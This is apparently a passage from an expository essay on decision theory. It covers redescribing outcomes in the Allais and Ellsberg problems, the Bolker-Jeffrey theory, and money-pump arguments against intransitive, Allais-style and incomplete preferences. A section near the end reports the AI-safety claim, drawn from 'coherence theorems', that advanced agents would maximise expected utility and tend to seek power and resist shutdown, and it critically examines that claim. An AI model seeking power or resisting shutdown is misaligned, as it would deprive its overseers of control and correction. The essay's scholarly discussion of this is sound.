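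Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the asymmetry can matter when the harm falls on particular people. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails the 1/6 of patients who have a certain gene, and another fails the 1/7 who have a different gene. Switching then kills identifiable patients whom the first antidote would have saved. No such group exists with the guns, so Gelman and Mikhaeil propose calculating the man's chance of survival with each gun before comparing them. The score for switching becomes ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive. Koch and colleagues point out that repairs of this kind remove the asymmetry, since the safer of two options then scores higher no matter how much extra weight harm gets. That seems to be the right result for the guns.

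The scores also depend on the combination of results each patient would have under the two treatments, which is a harder problem for the doctor. Suppose everyone whom the new treatment would kill would also have died with the old one. Then switching harms nobody and saves one person in 42, so the score is +1/84 instead of −1/21. The survival rates are the same in both cases, and no trial can tell the cases apart, because no patient receives both treatments. Koch and colleagues cite a proof that a policy's average utility can always be calculated from such data only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. A function that gives special weight to patients whom the new treatment kills but who would have lived with the old one does not have this form.

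### Chances as things people want

The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson allow people to care about chances and about what might have happened. How bad it is to end up with nothing may depend on whether you could have had something for certain, and a chance of winning may be worth having even if you lose.

Mongin and Baccelli describe Bradley's version of Ellsberg's problem, in which an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. An outcome now includes the bet's chance of winning given the urn's contents. Suppose Mira thinks the three possible urns are equally likely and values a chance p of the prize at √p, so each equal increase in her chance of winning is worth less than the one before.

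| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

Suppose an agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, and betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", as most people do. She has definite probabilities and maximises an expected value, but what she values is having a particular chance of winning, not having money.

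Mongin and Baccelli object that it would be more natural to add to the description the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn. That chance depends on the ball and the urn but not on the bet, and if outcomes include it, Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle again. But the description should include the chance of winning if that is what Mira cares about. The fuller description doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices by itself, because Mira would be indifferent between the two bets in each pair if she valued a chance p at p instead of √p. The same kind of formula appears in theories that economists developed as rivals to expected utility: average over the balls in an urn, apply a curved function to the result, then average over the urns. Whether this approach saves expected utility theory or replaces it is partly a question of terminology. Bradley and Stefánsson argue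 that rational people need not obey the usual theory, and they don't use their approach to defend it.

### If anything may count

If outcomes can be redescribed freely, any sequence of choices, however foolish, can be represented as maximising expected utility, by assigning utility 1 to "doing exactly that" and 0 to everything else. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such flexibility, zero is no longer the same as zero, and Tversky wrote in 1975 that without any constraints expected utility theory becomes empty.

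In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz accepts that if outcomes can be described more fully, no behaviour on its own can conflict with expected utility. He replies that many respectable scientific theories can also be tested only together with other assumptions. We know that players in a world chess championship want to win and can see the board, so we can tell when one of them has chosen badly. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of how people behave. It helps less in judging whether the choices in Allais's example are reasonable, because there we are not sure what the person may sensibly want.

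John Broome proposed a limit on how finely outcomes may be distinguished. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Maurice can avoid the cycle by distinguishing "home instead of Rome" from "home instead of the mountains". Broome would allow this only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are therefore transitive if cowardice is worth caring about, and otherwise cyclic and irrational. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but only once we have decided what it is rational to care about. Broome uses this against the view, often traced to David Hume, that people can be irrational in how their preferences fit together but not in what they want.

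One answer is that a person must settle what matters to her before the theory applies. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that a decision problem is supposed to capture everything relevant to the agent, so decision theory cannot be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. On this view, the axioms are not empty for Maurice, who presumably knows whether he minds being a coward, but they are still empty for an observer who sees only his choices.

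James Dreier objected to Broome's rule on the grounds that even if someone could sensibly have cared about cowardice, Maurice may not have, and if he didn't, his preferences really are circular. Dreier would distinguish outcomes only when the person prefers one to the other, and would find out by asking. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed rules, but doubt that it works for Allais's problem. Someone may well say that she would have regretted taking B without having any view on whether "nothing" should appear as two outcomes in a table.

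They also require a redescription not only to remove the conflict but also to lead to a worked-out theory from which the choices follow. If winning nothing is treated as two different outcomes, the sure-thing principle no longer applies to Allais's choices, so it neither forbids nor explains them. They find that redescription fails this test for Allais and comes close to passing it for Ellsberg, where the improvement comes mostly from describing the urn, rather than the prizes, in more detail.

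That demand seems too strict for the mother with the treat, whose reason is clear without any theory. But it is fair when the new feature explains nothing outside the example. Schwarz imagines someone who faces Allais's choices near the end of her life. The draw will take place after her death, and the money will go to her children, who will never learn how it was won. Nobody will feel regret or disappointment, yet she might still choose A and D. Schwarz would then add "took an avoidable risk" to the outcome. This description fits her choices, and she may care about avoiding such risks. Buchak would instead say that she has an attitude to risk that expected utility leaves out, but it is hard to find a choice of hers that the two would predict differently.

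In a blog post, Schwarz notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Buchak's theory in this way, using the ordinary averaging rule and restricting the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to do the same for regret. Schwarz concedes that they may be right for some purposes, but thinks it unfortunate that people call both projects "expected utility theory".

### Lotteries that nobody could face

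Detailed outcomes also undermine the theorems we use to derive utilities. To find the utility of an outcome, we compared having it for certain with a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. But nobody can have "nothing, to my great surprise" for certain. A similar problem arises for the mother. If she cares how the treat is given, her outcomes include "my son gets it without any draw" and "my daughter gets it without any draw". A lottery between these two would be contradictory, because it would use a draw to reach an outcome in which there was no draw. Schwarz concludes that we can't expect her to have a preference about such a lottery, so either completeness or most of the other axioms lose their plausibility.

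Savage's theory similarly assumes preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that brings "$5 million, with regret at missing a larger prize" even when no larger prize was available. This assumption can be weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions a result by Gaifman and Liu that is essentially Savage's but assumes only two acts that each give the same outcome in every state.

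Koch and colleagues avoid impossible outcomes, but they need comparisons between situations that nobody chooses between. The man with the guns must rank "I kept the old gun, and either would have spared me" against "I switched, and only the new one would have spared me". If he ranks only the options he has in a given situation, we can add the same amount to the utility of both guns in, for example, the cases where only the old one would have spared him, without changing his choices. So in those cases we could either subtract 1 from the new gun's utility because it kills him or add 1 to the old gun's because it spares him. The first looks like a horror of doing harm and the second like satisfaction at having left things alone, but he would make the same choices between the guns either way.

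Frank Ramsey's method from the 1920s uses gambles of the form "a if N, and b if not". N must be something the person doesn't care about, such as whether a distant coin lands heads. We don't have to think of such a gamble as something she could do, so Schwarz thinks the method may still work when outcomes are described in detail. But it still requires a chance event that she doesn't care about.

In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey found a way to do without both lotteries and neutral coins. Their theory ranks propositions, roughly by how glad the person would be to learn that they are true. In place of a lottery between a and b, it uses the proposition "a or b", which is possible whenever a or b is. The mother can certainly consider "one of my children gets the treat without a draw". If a and b can't both be true, the desirability V and the probability P satisfy

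V(a or b) = [P(a)V(a) + P(b)V(b)] / [P(a) + P(b)].

For example, if a has probability 0.2 and desirability 1, and b has probability 0.1 and desirability 4, then "a or b" has desirability (0.2 + 0.4)/0.3 = 2. The main axiom is that "a or b" lies between a and b when one is better than the other, and is as good as both when they are equally good. Another axiom makes it possible to test whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms can always be represented by a desirability function V and a probability function P if they are also complete, transitive and continuous.

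However, more than one pair of probabilities and desirabilities represents these preferences. Let V be a proposition's desirability, with V = 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true. For a suitable number c, we can multiply the probability of every proposition by cV + 1 and divide its desirability by the same amount, and the new pair represents the same preferences. Suppose heads and tails each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. If c = 0.2, heads gets probability 0.6 and desirability about 0.83, and tails gets 0.4 and −1.25. The average desirability, weighted by probability, is still 0. So Mira's preferences don't determine whether she thinks the coin is fair and likes heads as much as she dislikes tails, or thinks heads is more likely and dislikes tails more than she likes heads.

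Bolker showed that the probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, but unlimited utilities bring the difficulties that Christiano found. James Joyce instead adds the person's judgements about which propositions are more probable. This works, but we then start with beliefs instead of deriving them from preferences. Mongin and Baccelli also find the theory's other assumptions demanding. Every proposition must divide into smaller ones without end, and only a contradiction may have probability zero.

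### What stays unrepresented

Suppose we may label an outcome with anything about the lottery it came from, such as the lottery's average or odds, but not with the other lotteries the person could have chosen. If a utility function over the labelled outcomes fits her preferences, the lotteries' expected utilities are a ranking function. Conversely, if she has a ranking function, we can label each outcome with its lottery and use the lottery's value under that function as the outcome's utility. So with these labels, expected utility can represent exactly those preferences that have a ranking function.

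Fuller descriptions of outcomes can accommodate Allais's and Ellsberg's choices, the holiday coin, Mira's liking for early news and even the investor who ranks gambles by their median, but redescription is better justified in some of these cases than in others. Someone who tosses a coin for the suspense can say what she gets out of it, and we can check whether she also likes surprise menus. The investor who uses medians would have to treat "$10 from a gamble with a median of $10" and "$10 from a gamble with a median of $0" as different outcomes, though the money buys the same things and she may never think about the gamble again.

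No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle, so each outcome's label has to mention what the person turned down. This suits Maurice, because what he turned down may leave him thinking of himself as a coward for months. It doesn't suit Mira's flats, because flat A has the same rent and rooms whether she took it instead of B or instead of C. It suits the self-torturer even less, because his pain at setting 500 doesn't depend on whether he could have stopped at 499. Labels for pairs also don't settle what someone should do when all three flats are available. Koch and colleagues can instead use one utility function for the whole list of options, which always gives a transitive ranking. But then whether Mira prefers A to B may depend on what C is like, even when she can't have C.

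Describing outcomes more fully doesn't remove incomparability either. If Mira can't rank two careers, she still can't rank them when we add the weather to both descriptions. In the pizza example, we could say that she values keeping whichever pizza she has. This would explain why she doesn't swap, but she may feel no such attachment, in which case the explanation misdescribes her preferences.

Describing outcomes more fully doesn't help with the drinker who puts wine before bread, for the same reason. A function that represented the drinker's preferences over more detailed outcomes would also represent them over outcomes that differ only in wine and bread, and Debreu proved that no function can do that. The same goes for Mira's ranking of lotteries by survival and then by socks, so labelling her outcomes with the risk she took doesn't help. Only a label that names the rejected option would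 fit every choice she makes between two lotteries. The lottery she prefers could then get a utility of 1 and the other 0, but labels like that would fit anyone's choices.

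## Does a person with such preferences lose by them?

Representation theorems connect the axioms with utility functions, but they give no reason to obey the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* acknowledges that without such a reason, an argument from the axioms for maximising expected utility is incomplete. The best-known attempt to supply one is the money pump argument. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person, that leaves her with less than she could have kept for free. If violating an axiom exposes her to such trades, her preferences fail by her own standards.

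In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson builds a money pump against three of the axioms and something close to one against continuity. The victim must know in advance every offer she will get, since losing to a better-informed trader would show only that she was ignorant. The trader doesn't have to exist, because Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation.

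### Paying for what you already have

The first published example dates from 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because the better title is worth the small loss of pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. She pays the dean $20 for each switch. After three switches, she is back to her original offer and has lost $60.

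A candidate who foresees this can avoid it. If she held the associate post, she would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second switch would leave her where she began, $60 poorer. She therefore stops after the first switch. She then has the assistant post and $20 less, which she prefers to the original offer. Reasoning like this, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction.

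Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a sequence of offers that exploits even people who look ahead. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean stops making offers as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full professor, minus $20 | offer 2 |
| 2 | associate professor | offer 3 |
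| 3 | assistant professor | full professor |

At the third offer she would take the assistant post. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. So at the first offer she is choosing between a full professorship minus $20 and an associate post, and she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. A longer chain of such offers can raise the price above a million dollars, provided that slightly raising or lowering the price of every option doesn't change her preferences.

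A weakness of earlier money pumps against people who look ahead is that they required the person to trust her own rationality even after an irrational choice. In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence, so she needs to trust her rationality only at points she could reach without an irrational choice.

The argument still has two important premises. One is that she will pay at least a little for something she prefers. The other, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that her choice at each point should depend only on what she can still get, not on what she has turned down.

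Arif Ahmed proposes that she regulate herself by avoiding any step that might lead to a result she would not pick from the full list of results. She would never pick a full professorship minus $20 from that list, so she refuses the first offer. But she can predict that she will then end up as an associate professor, and she would rather pay the $20.

Others reply that the professorship was never available for free, since she couldn't make her later self refuse the assistant post, so paying was sensible. Gustafsson agrees that paying was sensible given her preferences, but blames those preferences for making the free option unavailable.

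Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that strict cycles are only one way to violate transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he can't taste the difference. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson's solution is to offer him gambles on a die roll.

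| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| H | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

F gives him a better cup than G on a roll of 1 or 2, and an equally good one otherwise. In the same way, G is better than H on a 5 or 6, and H is better than F on a 3 or 4. If he follows the dominance principle of always preferring a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse, he prefers F to G, G to H, and H to F, and the dean's method works on him. But the three gambles give the same chances of the same cups. A drinker who considers only the chances of getting each cup must find the gambles equally good, so he has a reason to reject the dominance principle instead of his preferences.

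### Before and after the draw

With r(p) = p² in Buchak's formula, Mira preferred Allais's sure $1 million (A) to B, but would have switched to B if she had learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven. A trader can exploit this switch. Suppose Mira holds A and knows what the trader will offer.

| Time | Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the draw | pay $5,000 to hear no more offers | $995,000 for certain | the draw goes ahead |
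| after a ticket from 1 to 11 | swap the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million | the gamble | $1 million |
| after a ticket from 12 to 100 | none | | $1 million |

She knows she would accept the second offer, so refusing the first gives her the same chances as B, which is worth 0.9901 to her. If her utility is proportional to money up to a million, $995,000 is worth more, at 0.995, so she pays for the first offer. She could have had the full million, whichever ticket came up, by refusing both offers.

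Another person with Allais's preferences might keep the million after hearing the news. The trader can then use the second pair of options, C and D. If she held D and the ticket was from 1 to 11, she would swap D's gamble for a sure million, so holding D with that swap available would amount to holding C. She prefers D to C, so she would pay in advance to keep D and receive no more offers.

Gustafsson also has a version for people with no preference between the million and the gamble. Suppose someone holds a coin flip between B and C, the option she likes less in each pair. After the flip, she would pay a little to swap B for A, or C for D. But a coin flip between A and D gives the same chance of each result as the flip she already had, so she would pay for nothing. If she looks ahead, she will pay a smaller sum in advance to stop the offers. The same method works against Ellsberg's choices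 if we also assume that she prefers a gamble to one with the same chances in which every result costs her a little more.

These money pumps work only against people whose preferences reverse. Someone who judges lotteries by their worst result prefers a dry concert to an evening at home, but is indifferent between them when each carries a 50% chance of getting soaked. To derive a reversal from this, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and the principle that improving one possible result always improves a lottery. People who follow the worst-case rule can reject that principle, because their rule violates it, but they then have to admit that they wouldn't pay anything to improve any result except the worst.

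### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that people can avoid such losses by *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and keeping to it even when they would choose differently without it. Mira could decide before the draw to refuse both offers, and then do so. She would have $5,000 more than if she had paid, whichever ticket came up.

Machina gave a reason why Mira might keep to the plan. The mother with one treat would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin has come up for her daughter, she no longer wants to toss it, although a mother who had not yet tossed it would. If she ignored the risk her son has already run, she would have to toss again after every toss. Mira could similarly say that the draw so far is part of the gamble she accepted, so she shouldn't treat the remaining eleven tickets as a new gamble.

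Gustafsson replies that we can explain the mother's case without appealing to past risks, because getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it as the favourite. He is right about the mother, but such a difference is harder to find for Mira. A million dollars buys the same things whether or not she once planned to keep it. If she says she cares about the plan itself, Gustafsson answers that her reasons for adopting it no longer apply once the first offer has passed.

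Gustafsson also asks how she keeps to the plan. If she changes her preferences so that she wants the million more than the gamble, she has given up the preferences she was defending. If she makes herself unable to accept the second offer, she has used an option that wasn't part of the original problem, and the trader could charge her for it. If she still prefers the gamble and refuses it anyway, she is acting against her own preference, which he considers irrational.

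McClennen's followers needn't accept this last objection. Two of Gustafsson's premises are that people should never pay for what they could keep for nothing, and that they should consider only what they can still get. Someone with Mira's preferences can't satisfy both. Gustafsson blames the preferences, but a resolute chooser rejects the second premise instead and can point out that following it cost $5,000. The pump alone doesn't show which of them is right.

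Resolute choice helps the candidate with the dean less than it helps Mira, who ranks all her plans and can keep to the best one. Whichever post the candidate decides to hold, she prefers another that she could have had, so she has no best plan to keep to.

### Pumping someone who puts survival first

Suppose Mira compares lotteries by her chance of survival and considers money only when the chances are equal. She is about to take a ferry that has a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking, and she pays a trader $1,000 to remove the risk. She would also pay $1,000 to remove a risk of one in a trillion, or any smaller one, so the trader can charge her that much for a service that will almost certainly make no difference. Similarly, the dying patient who would choose surgery with any chance of success would presumably pay any sum for the tiniest chance of a long life.

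Neither of them pays for something they could have kept for free. Mira gets a slightly better chance of surviving, which is what she most wants. Gustafsson therefore needs the further premise that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He finds this compelling, but perhaps less so than the principle behind the other pumps. In a footnote he limits the argument to people who don't rationally prefer some things infinitely more than others. Mira can answer that survival matters infinitely more to her than money, which is the preference in question.

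No finite series of trades can money-pump Mira. Such a series involves finitely many comparisons, and an ordinary utility function that values survival highly enough would agree with her on all of them. She would therefore make the same trades as someone who maximises expected utility, who cannot be pumped. The remaining objection is that her priorities are fanatical. That may be true, but it is a criticism of what she values rather than of the consistency of her preferences.

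### Two pizzas and four offers

Ruth Chang described a money pump for incomparable options in 1997. Suppose Mira has a voucher for a mushroom pizza with a dollar off. A trader offers to swap it for a full-price anchovy pizza, and then to swap that for a full-price mushroom pizza. She has no preference in either choice, so she might accept both offers and end up paying a dollar more for the pizza she started with.

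But she could refuse either offer without acting against any preference, so the trader might only end up exchanging one pizza for another. Gustafsson concedes that this is not a plausible way to exploit anyone. He argues that Mira should refuse the first swap as a precaution, because it can't lead to anything she prefers to the discounted mushroom pizza and might lead to something worse.

If this precaution is a rational requirement, a longer sequence forces her to pay. Suppose she has a mushroom pizza and would still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy even if either one cost a dollar or two more.

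| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mushroom, minus $1 | offer 2 |
| 2 | mushroom, minus $2 | offer 3 |
| 3 | anchovy | offer 4 |
| 4 | anchovy, minus $1 | mushroom |

At the fourth offer she might choose either option. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving her with anchovy minus $1, and can't get her anything she prefers to the free anchovy she gets by accepting. So she accepts the third offer as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between mushroom minus $2 and anchovy, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with mushroom minus $2, and can't get her anything she prefers to the mushroom minus $1 she gets by accepting. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for a pizza she could have kept for nothing.

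The argument depends heavily on the requirement of precaution, which Gustafsson derives from separability and three further principles. First, if a person knows what offers are coming, it is irrational to turn down an option and then take a worse version of it. Second, whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. Third, if her beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice. The requirement applies even if Mira is certain that she would make the later choices well, which is hard to accept. Paying to avoid temptation makes sense for someone who expects to give in, but Mira can refuse the bad options later without going against any preference.

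The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that people like Mira never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, if Mira turns down the free anchovy pizza, she won't later pay a dollar for it. She ends up with one of the pizzas and loses nothing.

Such policies work quite generally. Suppose Mira's strict preferences are transitive and she knows the finitely many possible sequences of offers. Then at least one available plan leads to a result that is no worse than any other plan's, and she can choose such a plan and keep to it. Anything she can still get later was also available at the start, so none of it is better than what her plan will give her, and she never has to act against a preference. If chance also affects the results, the same argument works as long as her preferences satisfy independence, because a continuation that was better after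 some turn of events would have made the whole plan better in advance.

Gustafsson objects that the free anchovy is no longer available at the fourth offer, so Mira has no reason to reject anchovy minus $1 because she lost the free one. This shows that she could accept the fourth offer without being irrational. But she needs some way to decide when she has no preference, and she may decide by remembering what she has turned down. Gustafsson would have to rule out this way of deciding to show that incomparability forces her to lose. Resolute choice is therefore much easier to defend here than in Allais's problem, where keeping to the plan meant giving up something she preferred.

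In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when small-improvement arguments show that preferences are incomplete. Their conclusion is similarly favourable: the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and may do so only if the underlying preferences are complete.

If incomplete preferences are permissible, some of the other pumps fail too. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law, and argues that allowing such gaps defeats the pump for transitivity. Gustafsson's full arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. But his pumps against strict cycles and against Allais's choices don't, so a defence of incomparability doesn't protect the candidate or Buchak's followers from these pumps.

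### The dispute over coherence theorems

A plan is *dominated* if another available plan is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated plans. They have inferred that advanced artificial agents will be expected utility maximisers, and many have added that such agents would tend to seek power and resist shutdown.

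Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that people whose preferences violate expected utility can be led into dominated plans, and found that none proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about dominated plans. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, restrict a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated plans, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments reach roughly the right conclusion, but they depend on substantial premises such as precaution.

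He is right about these theorems. One could still turn Gustafsson's arguments into theorems by adding separability, precaution and their other premises to the assumptions. The dispute would then be about whether a rational person, or an advanced machine, must satisfy those assumptions.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them. For example, by Mira's two standards for pizza, pepperoni beats mushroom and anchovy is incomparable with both. Suppose a restaurant tosses a fair coin. On heads it brings her a mushroom pizza and offers to swap it for anchovy. On tails it brings anchovy and offers to swap it for pepperoni. She can accept or refuse each swap, so she has four plans.

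| On heads | On tails | Average utility by taste | Average utility by how filling it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep mushroom | keep anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| keep mushroom | take pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| take anchovy | keep anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| take anchovy | take pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

If she always keeps what she has when she has no preference, she follows the first plan, which is worse than the last by both standards. This is true even without taking averages, because both plans give her an even chance of anchovy, but otherwise she gets mushroom under the first plan and pepperoni under the last. If she commits to both swaps, she acts as if she ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

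This loss differs from those in the money pumps because Mira doesn't pay for something she could have kept, and whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between what she gets and what she could have had. Bales and colleagues hold that she may choose any action whose result is no worse in any state, which would let her keep both pizzas. Gustafsson does not treat every missed gain as a sign of irrationality, because an infinite series of offers can force one on anybody who likes money. Suppose a trader keeps adding a dollar to a person's winnings until she stops him, but takes everything back and charges her a dollar if she never does. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by waiting. Mira, however, has only four plans, so she can easily avoid the dominated one.

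Mira can do this without completing her preferences. The philosopher Sami Petersen has stated a formal rule that lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid dominated plans. If Mira compares whole plans and keeps to the one she chooses, she rules out only the first of the four. The other three remain permissible and correspond to different rankings. For example, if she keeps the mushroom pizza on heads and takes pepperoni on tails, she acts as if anchovy came last.

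The claim that she will look like a maximiser is still partly true. If she can also choose between plans at random, every undominated plan maximises weighted utility for some weights on taste and filling. Taking both swaps is optimal for any weight on taste from ⅓ to ⅔. She could use different weights for the next set of offers, but this can leave her worse off. For example, if she refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy tonight and anchovy for pepperoni tomorrow, she gets a mushroom and an anchovy pizza over the two days, when she could have had an anchovy and a pepperoni.

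The pressure towards a single utility function therefore depends on how far ahead she plans. If she treats her whole life as one decision problem and avoids dominated plans, some fixed set of weights fits everything she does. But her preferences don't determine which set, and she never needs to rank options that make no difference to her plan. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a careless rule for handling incomparable options can lead to losses, but Thornley and Petersen have shown that someone with incomplete preferences can avoid those losses if she remembers her plan. So designers of artificial agents can't predict that the agents will have complete preferences just because they dislike dominated plans. The designers would also need to know how the agents choose when they have no preference.

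### Losses in real life

Gustafsson cites a finding by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) that people don't keep paying a trader who exploits their inconsistent preferences. He doesn't think this threatens his argument, since someone who changes her preferences after a loss seems to have learned from it. But the finding does show that the sums in the examples are poor estimates of what inconsistent preferences cost people.

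In 2011, the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a more practical measure, the *money pump index*, which estimates how much a trader could make from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket X for $20 in a week when Y costs $18, and buys Y for $20 in a week when X costs $19. Each week she passes up a cheaper basket that she buys in the other week. A trader who could buy each basket at its lower price and sell it to her at the price she paid would make $2 on Y and $1 on X, or 7.5% of the $40 she spent. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) reuses the supermarket scanner data that Echenique, Lee and Shum had made available. Ordinary mistakes and changes of taste can also raise the index, so a shopper with a positive score need not have cyclic preferences.
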